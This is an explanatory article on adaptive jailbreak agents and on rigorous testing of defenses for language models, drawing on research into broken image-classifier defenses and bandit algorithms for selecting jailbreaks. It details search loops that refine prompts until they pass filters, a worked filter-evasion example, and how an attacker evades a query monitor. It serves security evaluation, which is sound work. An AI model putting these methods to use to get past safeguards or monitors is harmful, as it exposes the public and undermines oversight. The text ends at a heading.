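# Adaptive jailbreak agents as search, and how to test defenses against them

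## What is an adaptive jailbreak agent, and what is a defense test?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce the next words of a passage. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that read email or book travel run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or phishing, and often add filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a forbidden answer despite these safeguards. An adaptive jailbreak agent is a program, usually built on a second language model, that searches for jailbreaks by trial and error. It sends a message, reads the reply, estimates how close it came to getting the forbidden answer, and chooses what to try next.

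A defense test is an experiment in which someone attacks a protected model and counts how often the attacks work. The count depends heavily on the attacker. A script that sends a fixed list of prompts and an agent that learns from the replies can produce very different counts for the same defense.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. "Direct" means that the attacker prompts the system as an ordinary user.

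In the usual kind of prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's messages, and one of them contains text telling the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish them. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and notes that the user is often the one harmed. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections typically leak a particular person's data, delete their files or send messages in their name.

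People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The confusion arises partly because users can inject too, by typing text that overrides the instructions an application's developer placed ahead of the conversation (the *system prompt*). *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, therefore defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content the model's safety training taught it to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding trusted instructions. Under these definitions, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out only an injection. Using role-play to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, while planting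 text that makes a model produce forbidden content is both.

For attackers who learn, the practical difference between attempting a jailbreak and hiding text in a web page is the feedback they get. A user who attempts a jailbreak reads every reply, but someone who hides text in a web page may never find out what the assistant did with it unless they can test the attack on a copy of the system.

### What defenders do

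Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort published defenses into four groups:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to the text the model reads, for example by repeating the user's request after an untrusted document.
- Training defenses adjust the model itself, using examples of attacks, so that it learns to resist them.
- Filtering defenses place a separate detector before or after the model and block whatever the detector classifies as unsafe.
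- Secret checks rely on something the attacker does not know: one such defense asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the key fails to come back.

Designers can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a compromised model can do, for instance by giving it access to untrusted sources only through narrow interfaces. This reduces the damage from a successful attack more than it reduces the chance of one.

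### The parts of a test

NIST describes automated testing as a setup with an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The *target* here means everything under attack, including filters. If the model writes a harmful answer and an output filter deletes it, the attack on the target has failed. The *attacker* is the program or person that writes the inputs. The *judge* decides whether a reply counts as a success, and may be a word list, a trained classifier, a language model or a human.

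*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the filter, which are easy to confuse because both may be classifiers that read replies. The filter, or monitor, is a safety mechanism that the deployed system can apply. The experimenter uses the judge only to measure the outcome.

The verdict also depends on what the judge reads. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse and turns it into a disguised prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model answers $P_j$ with a reply $R$, and the judge compares $R$ with $P_{harm}$ without considering $P_j$. The judge uses the original request because the disguise may have changed it almost beyond recognition, and a reply can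 suit the disguised prompt perfectly but be no use to the attacker.

The usual summary of a test is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. Of 76 papers on attacking language models that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 66 reported one. Unfortunately the name covers two quantities. Wan and colleagues describe the ASR as the proportion of *attempts* that the judge counts as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it over *goals*, meaning the separate harmful requests on the tester's list:

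$$ASR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ at goal } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

Here $n$ is the number of goals and $K$ is the maximum number of attempts allowed at each. Suppose a tester has 50 goals, makes 10 attempts at each, and succeeds exactly once on 25 of them. The same 500 replies give an ASR of 50% if the denominator is goals and 5% if it is attempts, so an ASR reported without its denominator means very little.

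Attempts can be measured in turns or rounds. A *turn* is one message and one reply within a conversation, where the target has access to everything that came before. A *round* is one attempt in a series, and it may start a new conversation. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses rounds that each start a new conversation. The attacker uses earlier replies to adjust its approach, while the target has no memory and processes each message as if it were the first.

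The *budget* is the limit on the queries, turns, retries, restarts, computation or money an attacker may use. Budgets vary enormously. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is an early automated attack that optimizes a short string of characters appended to a request. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nguyen and colleagues allowed at most nine replies from the target per goal when they ran PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. The budget, together with what the attacker knows, sees and can do, makes up the *threat model*, the set of assumptions under which a test result holds.

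### Propose, score, select, update

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues break into four steps. The attacker *proposes* one or more candidate inputs. It *scores* them, typically by sending them to the target and grading the responses. It then *selects* the most promising candidates and *updates* whatever it uses to produce the next ones.

The techniques differ most in the update step. A person trying prompts by hand updates their idea of what the target lets through. Gradient methods use the target's gradients to estimate which small change to the text would help, make that change and repeat. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a model, and the update changes its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. Search methods can leave the attacker's weights unchanged and update a record of past attempts, which the attacker model reads before writing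 the next one. Jailbreak agents usually work in this last way.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) includes a compact example of an adaptive attacker. One language model proposes injections, another grades the target's response to each from 0 to 10, and a pool stores the injections that survive selection. The whole search can run the target only a fixed number of times. The attacker sees the target's actions and whether the attack worked, but not the target's internal state.

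A grading scale lets the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Almost every early attempt fails, so if the score were just the judge's verdict of success or failure, nearly all of them would score the same. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the problem into random search, so their own search attack also used written feedback, including the target's replies.

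In Li and colleagues' multi-turn attacks, the attacker works in two steps at each turn. It first revises its strategy based on the history so far, then writes a message that carries the strategy out. The attack succeeds as soon as the score reaches a set threshold, and fails if the turns run out first.

### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an agent has one goal and at most 20 rounds, each in a fresh conversation. A scorer grades every reply from 0 to 10, and replies that score 8 or higher go to the judge.

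The agent first presents the request as part of an innocent task, and the target refuses. The agent rewords the tactic twice and gets the same flat refusal. With three zeros on record, it drops the tactic and tries another in round 4. The target still declines the main request but discusses some background it had withheld before, so the scorer gives the reply a 3. A yes-or-no judge would count round 4 as another failure, but the score gives the agent its first evidence of progress.

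The agent writes three variants of the round-4 message, but they score 4, 5 and 5, so progress has stalled. In round 8 it combines the part of the wording that drew out the background with a third tactic, and the new message scores 7. A small revision in round 9 scores 9. The judge compares that reply with the original request and counts it as a success, and the agent stops with 11 rounds left.

Real runs can look much like this. Against one of the secret-check defenses, Nasr and colleagues' attacker got immediate refusals at first, then found a few partial bypasses and quickly refined them. Against other defenses, its scores rose more gradually.

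The final check by a separate judge matters because a search will increase whatever the score rewards. In one of the same experiments, the attacker found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defense.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static test* runs a fixed set of attack prompts written before the attacker saw the defense. An *adaptive attack* is built or adjusted against a particular defense, using that defense's design or replies. The two can give very different results, as a small made-up example shows.

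Suppose a company collects 100 known jailbreak prompts and builds a filter to stop them. The filter gives each incoming message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. The company tests the filter on the same 100 prompts, and the filter blocks every one, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%.

A tester now takes one prompt from the list and has a program rewrite it, using the filter's risk score as feedback. The first three variants change only the wording, and the score stays at 0.98. The fourth changes the format of the message, and the score falls to 0.80. Because that change lowered the score, the program takes it further in variants five to eight, which score 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52. The filter blocks all of these, but the ninth variant scores 0.45 and passes. The model behind the filter answers it, and the judge confirms that the answer fulfills the original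 request.

Both results are correct. The filter does stop all 100 listed prompts, and it does fail against someone willing to make nine attempts.

They differ because they measure different things. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the target's reply to input $x$ counts as a success. The static test estimates the average of $p(x)$ over 100 chosen inputs. An attacker cares about the *largest* value of $p(x)$ over all the inputs they could send, and Damianakis and Psounis define the aim of an injection attack in just this form. The space of inputs is far too big to check. By their estimate there are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of only 50 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A zero on 100 of them puts no ceiling on the rest. A search cannot find the ceiling either, but each working input it turns up gives a floor: the worst case is at least this bad. (A single success shows only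 that $p(x)$ is above zero for that input. To learn how reliably it works, the tester has to send it again.)

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, calls static example attacks "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses". That seems right for testing whether a defense will hold against someone who keeps trying, but too harsh for less demanding tests. A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether known attacks still work after a software update. Many real attackers also just paste in a prompt they found online.

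Researchers disagree about how to classify a case between the two. Many papers test a defense with an existing attack program, which adapts in the sense that it adjusts its prompts based on the target's replies or internal numbers. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as an adaptive test if nobody has changed the program to suit the defense and it runs on a small budget. They want the attacker to start from how the defense works. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, they gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

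## What did broken image-classifier defenses teach about testing?

The requirement that attackers base their attacks on how a defense works comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "truck" or "cat" to a picture. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers broke about thirty published defenses for these programs and worked out why the original tests had missed the weaknesses.

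### Adversarial examples and gradients

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Given an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ correctly labels $y$, the attacker looks for a second image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

The second condition keeps the two images close. A common limit allows each color value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see.

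Attackers find such images with the same calculus that developers use for training. The *loss* $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. During training, developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjust the weights to lower it. A *white-box* attacker, who has a copy of the network, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

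$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection brings the result back inside the limit $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes only one step.

Testers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. This number is only an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it.

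### Ten detectors

Most early attempts to label altered images correctly did not work, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting those images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first was unaware of the detector, the second knew its design but had to train a substitute on different data, and the third had the detector's weights.

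When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had believed, even though the attacker didn't know a detector was present. One detector had caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while raising false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

The best-informed attacker merged the classifier and detector into one function, then ran an ordinary gradient attack on it. If the classifier has ten labels, the merged function has eleven, and the eleventh means "this image is an attack". One detector that had caught 98% of the unaware attacker's images caught none of the images made this way. The attacker had to alter the images only slightly more, by an average distance of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

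Another detector worked because of an accident in the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a statistical test separated natural images from altered ones very well. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural digits and slightly above zero after an attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the difference vanished.

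The detector that held up best ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. The merged function failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that their function was badly scaled for gradient descent. They wrote a new loss that summed over many random versions of the network, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger, though still invisible, and they called the detector the only defense they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first tailored attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector.

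### Why a blocked gradient is not robustness

By 2018, designers routinely tested defenses against strong gradient attacks, and some new defenses seemed to survive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the researchers called *obfuscated gradients*, meaning the design left attackers without a usable gradient. The researchers bypassed six of these completely and one partially.

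*Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. One defense recoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. To attack this defense, Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

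A second defense produced *stochastic* gradients by randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defense's designers had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

*Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise in very long chains of computation, where the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. A defense called PixelDefend used such a chain to clean up each image before classification. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy, but an attack that used an approximate gradient reduced it to 9%.

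In all of these cases, the adversarial examples still existed. The defenses only made gradients less useful for finding them, so they protected only against attackers who had no other method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) later described a very clear example. One published defense contained the operation $\log(\exp(y))$, which mathematically returns $y$ unchanged but in practice made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the operation broke the defense.

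The two ICLR defenses that did not obfuscate gradients both used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defense's claimed accuracy, but the better known of the two kept only 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so its protection was partial. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but scales poorly to large models, does not generalize to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

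### Defenses whose designers had tried to break them

The share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to see whether this had made evaluations reliable. Using existing techniques, they reduced every defense's accuracy well below the claimed figure, though not always to zero.

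Designers often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense. Others wrote a new attack whose objective was slightly wrong. One defense paired a classifier with a detector for each label, and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted label approved. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to resist. But the designers' attack rewarded a high score from *any* wrong label's detector, while an attacker needs approval only from the detector for the wrong label that the classifier predicts. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong label, pushed the classifier to predict it, raised that detector's score, and repeated this for every other wrong label. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images. A jailbreak search has the same problem when its score differs from what the judge measures.

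Another defense, *k*-winners-take-all, deliberately scrambled gradients by keeping only the largest signals in each layer of the network. Its designers reported 50% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 slightly and randomly altered copies of the image at each step. This is far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

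An informal "no-free-lunch" rule is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Testing a new defense against the attacks that broke earlier ones is therefore only a sanity check.

### A standard attack as a minimum

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed many failed evaluations to poor settings, such as a bad step size. Their tool, AutoAttack, has no settings to choose. It runs two versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls, a third gradient method that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

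"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" tested its ensemble, AutoAttack, on 49 published models without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. In 13 cases it was more than 10 points lower. Using different attacks mattered a great deal. On one model, the ensemble's first version of PGD left accuracy at 89%, while the second, which differed mainly in its loss function, reduced it to 0%.

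Tailoring an attack to the defense still helped. AutoAttack left one *k*-winners-take-all model with 18.5% accuracy, while the averaging attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced another model with the same defense to almost zero. AutoAttack also couldn't run directly on defenses that detect and reject inputs. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test, which seems right. It catches careless evaluations with little effort, but passing it is little evidence that a defense will withstand an attacker who has read its code.

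### The rules

These papers largely agree that testers should assume the attacker knows the defense. Athalye and colleagues would give the attacker at least the model's architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries. A defender may keep some things secret, such as the random numbers drawn for each image, but has to state in the threat model which things are secret.

The attack should also be adaptive and come after the defense is final. If the designers change the defense after a successful attack, the old attack no longer tests it, so somebody has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to the held-out data on which developers measure a finished model.

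A third rule lets readers check a test without running anything: more effort should never make an attack weaker. Suppose a weak attacker can choose inputs from a set $S$ and a stronger one from a larger set $S'$ that contains all of $S$. With $p(x)$ again the probability that input $x$ succeeds,

$$\max_{x \in S} p(x) \le \max_{x \in S'} p(x)$$

because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. If the measured results run the other way, the stronger search has gone wrong, and its failure is no evidence for the defense. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this:

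- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.
- Allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

A defense's own published results sometimes contain signs that it was tested too weakly. With adversarial training, the ones-and-zeros encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% against an attacker who had the weights, but only 67% against adversarial examples copied from a different model.

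### What does not carry over to language models

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have made these problems worse. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier broken many of the image-classifier defenses.

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, so following a gradient usually leads to a point that corresponds to no text. As a result, gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable, and tend to produce gibberish. Defenders of language models have no equivalent of PGD, which defenders of image classifiers can run with little compute as a first serious test.

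Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for image classifiers, because deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgment, while a misclassified truck is clearly an error. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack can also confuse both the target and the judge. And if a defense filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly whether or not it works, because it removes the replies the judge would have flagged.

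The limit $\epsilon$ has no equivalent for language models either. Attackers are usually allowed to write whatever they like, which makes defenses hard to compare and leaves it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user just typed proves very little. Companies also update hosted models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat a test.

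Finally, automated attacks on image classifiers had long outperformed humans, but Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that manual attacks on language models, which used role-play, long conversations and social engineering, still beat automated ones. This part of their argument is the most likely to be out of date because it relied on a study from 2024.

Some researchers see jailbreaks as conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a defender has to prevent one kind of behavior everywhere, while an image classifier must still be able to give every label in the right context. Even if that makes defenses easier to build, a tester still has to decide which replies count as the behavior.

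The rules about attacker knowledge and tailoring apply unchanged to language models, but the consistency checks need more care. When an image attacker without the weights beats one who has them, something is probably blocking the gradient. The same result is unremarkable with text, because gradient methods are already weak there. Budget checks still work, because an attacker with 100 queries can always stop after 10. A lower success rate with the larger budget therefore suggests a faulty search or chance.

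### Were attack papers held to a lower standard?

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers expect defenses to be nearly perfect but let attack papers assume almost anything. Its main example is a 2023 paper, *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, about fooling a system that flags improper access to patient files. The 2023 paper assumes that the attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. In another version of the attack, the attacker knows only part of the access log, but that part still comes to about 24,700 entries a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a physician would see around 140.

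They also complain that the usual threat model rules out ordinary security measures such as watching for suspicious queries. An attack in progress is easy to spot because the attacker sends many nearly identical images in a row. In their experiment, a PGD attacker always beat an adversarially trained classifier eventually when there was no monitor, but a monitor that remembered the last 50 queries caught the attacker in 93 of 100 runs.

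Then they let the attacker adapt by slipping harmless queries in between. With 35 rounds of these before each new attempt, the attacker won 25 runs out of 100, and with longer gaps it won almost every time. The monitor made the attack slower and the attack took more queries, but it did not stop an informed attacker. An attacker who guessed the gap wrong would still set off the alarm.

Athalye and colleagues wrote that artificial limits on an attacker's computing power are not meaningful. That is surely right for an attacker with a private copy of the model, because nobody can monitor a search on the attacker's own machine. It is less convincing for the many chatbots that attackers can reach only through a company's service, where every query costs money and risks a ban. These constraints are a reason to state the attacker's budget and include the service's monitoring in the system being tested,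 but they don't justify testing with an attacker who ignores the defense.

### Can AI agents write the tailored attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They had in mind fixed tools like AutoAttack, not language models that can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well models do this.

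The benchmark has 51 implementations of published image defenses in their original, messy research code, and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. For each defense, the agent can get the paper, the code and 1,000 images, and has to return the images altered within a set limit. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level. They caution that a break does not refute the original defense, since their implementation may have been simplified or poorly tuned.

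General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The benchmark's designers then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would: get the classifier running, make it differentiable, try one gradient step, and extend that to many steps. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses running and made 22 differentiable. A single step worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11, or 21%. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow them but never worked out how to repair them, a problem Athalye and colleagues had solved by hand in 2018. Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow.

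The results improved within the year. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the tidied-up defenses, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in untangling research code. Newer models have since replaced these, so the 2025 figures are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. Running the earlier agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so cost is unlikely to deter anyone.

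## When is choosing a tactic a bandit problem?

An attacker can use one of the many public jailbreaks instead of writing a new one, but a jailbreak that fails against one model may work well against another. Trying every known jailbreak on every request would take too many queries, so the attacker has to learn which ones work while using them. At each attempt, they choose between repeating the tactic that has worked best so far and trying one they know little about. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for slot machines.

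### Arms, rewards and regret

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the bandit problem in the context of clinical trials, and Robbins later gave it its modern form. In such a trial, a doctor wants to learn which of two treatments works better, but also wants to give the better one to as many current patients as possible.

The basic bandit problem in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) has $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, an algorithm picks one arm $a_t$ and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For a jailbreak agent, the arms are tactics, a round is one attempt, and the reward is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average reward $\mu(a)$ of arm $a$ is then that tactic's chance of success. The algorithm receives only the reward of the arm it picked, so an attempt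 doesn't show whether another tactic would have worked on the same request.

*Regret* measures how much the algorithm loses by having to learn:

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the success chance of the best arm. The first term is the expected number of successes if the attacker used that arm every round, and the sum is the expected number from the arms they picked. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than $T$, because the average regret per round then shrinks toward zero.

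Suppose an attacker has three tactics with success chances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, doesn't know which is which, and can make 100 attempts. Picking at random gives an expected $100 \times (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40)/3 = 18.3$ successes. Always using the best tactic gives 40, so random choice has a regret of 21.7.

The attacker could instead try each tactic ten times and use the most successful one for the other 70 attempts. The trials produce 5.5 successes on average, and the remaining attempts produce 28 if the attacker picks the best tactic, for a total of 33.5 and a regret of 6.5. But the best tactic has the most successes outright only about 90% of the time, and accounting for ties and mistakes lowers the expected total to about 32. Longer trials would make mistakes rarer but use more attempts on weak tactics.

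### How the standard algorithms choose

Slivkins calls this plan *explore-first*. Its weakness is that the attacker sets the number of trials in advance, so a tactic that has failed nine times in a row still gets a tenth trial.

Skipping the trials can be worse. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a greedy algorithm that always picks the arm with the highest estimated success rate. Suppose three arms succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and every estimate starts at 50%. If the algorithm happens to begin with the 70% arm and succeeds twice, it keeps using that arm. Its estimate settles near 70% while the other two stay at 50%, so the algorithm never switches to the better arms. A common fix, *epsilon-greedy*, picks a random arm in a small share of rounds. This prevents the algorithm from getting stuck, but it keeps trying arms that have already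 proved bad.

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) method gives each arm a bonus for being little tested. It has three steps:

1. Try every arm once.
2. Before each later round, calculate a score for every arm:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_t(a)}}$$

3. Pick the arm with the highest score, record the reward and go back to step 2.

Here $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The square-root term is a margin of error, wide enough that the arm's true success chance is very unlikely to exceed the score. An arm can score highly because it has done well or because it has had few tries, and either is a reason to pick it.

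The margin is cautious. In the example with 100 attempts, it is still 0.96 after ten tries of a tactic, much larger than the 0.30 gap between the two best tactics. By a rough calculation, UCB would get about 28 successes, fewer than the cruder explore-first plan. UCB works better in longer runs or with a smaller margin.

*Thompson sampling* handles uncertainty by drawing random numbers. For rewards of 0 or 1 it works as follows:

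1. Give each arm two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1.
2. In each round, draw one random number per arm from the distribution Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), which describes how plausible each possible success chance is, given the counts.
3. Use the arm with the largest number.
4. Add 1 to that arm's $\alpha$ after a success or to its $\beta$ after a failure.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, two arms have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five tries with two successes. Thompson sampling would pick the 600-success arm about 82% of the time, the barely tested arm 18% and the 400-success arm almost never. Those percentages match each arm's chance of being the best. Epsilon-greedy would split its random picks evenly among the three arms, even though the 400-success arm has almost no chance of being the best.

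UCB and Thompson sampling both rely on each arm having a fixed success chance. *EXP3* drops that assumption and keeps a weight for each arm:

1. Set every weight $w_i$ to 1.
2. In each round, turn the weights into probabilities, with a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that keeps every arm in play:

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

3. Draw an arm $i$ with these probabilities and observe its reward $r$.
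4. Multiply that arm's weight by $\exp\left(\frac{\lambda r}{K p_i}\right)$ and leave the others alone.

Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often the algorithm picks an arm. A success from an arm with a 5% chance of being picked counts ten times as much in the exponent as one from an arm with a 50% chance. Without the correction, an arm could gain weight just from being popular early on. (Some fuzzers, programs that look for software bugs by varying inputs, use bandit rules like these to decide which input to vary next.)

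### Seventy jailbreaks against fifteen models

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether someone without expertise could use such algorithms to choose among 70 known jailbreaks. They targeted 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so stronger ones have since replaced them.

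The attack had two phases. During exploration, the algorithm tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 harmful requests and updated its rule for choosing jailbreaks after each verdict from a judge. During exploitation, it applied the rule to 1,239 new requests, and in most experiments it did not update the rule further. The judge was another language model, Gemma 3 27B, which agreed with reference labels about 94% of the time. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request would have taken about 630,000 queries per target.

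The most striking result was on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests, while the popular jailbreak with the highest average success rate across all 15 targets succeeded on only 6%. The algorithm found a jailbreak that worked on this model but that an attacker choosing by reputation would have passed over.

The average gain was smaller. Shukla and colleagues ran one version in which the exploration requests left out the subject area the attacker would later target, such as finance or health care. The table gives the average share of requests that succeeded when each was attempted once.

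| Algorithm | Verdicts seen per exploration request | Uses the request's text | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | All 70 | No | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | 1 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | 1 | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | 1 | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | 1 | Yes | 47.2% |

The popular jailbreak averaged 73% on the same requests, so Thompson sampling gained about 12 percentage points over using it everywhere, and EXP3 gained nothing. Requests with no jailbreak already succeeded 44% of the time. Many of these targets were weakly protected, so the averages are little evidence of what the algorithms would achieve against a well-defended system.

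In another experiment, the attacker could draw up to five different jailbreaks for each request, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked. The average ASR over requests reached 97%. Much of this comes from the extra tries, since an attacker with a 50% chance at each of five independent tries would also succeed 97% of the time.

The poor results of the last three algorithms in the table are surprising, because these *contextual* algorithms had more information than the others. They receive a numerical summary of each request combined with each jailbreak and can choose different jailbreaks for different requests. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why they did worse, but suspect a poor match between the summaries and the prediction methods. The summaries had only 10 to 32 numbers, and all three algorithms predicted success with a linear formula. Context could still help, because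 the gain from drawing several jailbreaks suggests that different ones work on different requests, and a better contextual algorithm could learn that pattern.

When Shukla and colleagues removed the exploration phase and had the algorithms learn on the 1,239 final requests, success dropped sharply for every algorithm that received one verdict per request. Those algorithms could try each of the 70 jailbreaks fewer than 18 times on average. Weighted majority held up only because it received verdicts for all 70 jailbreaks on every request, which took 70 times as many queries.

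### Was the simple alternative so bad?

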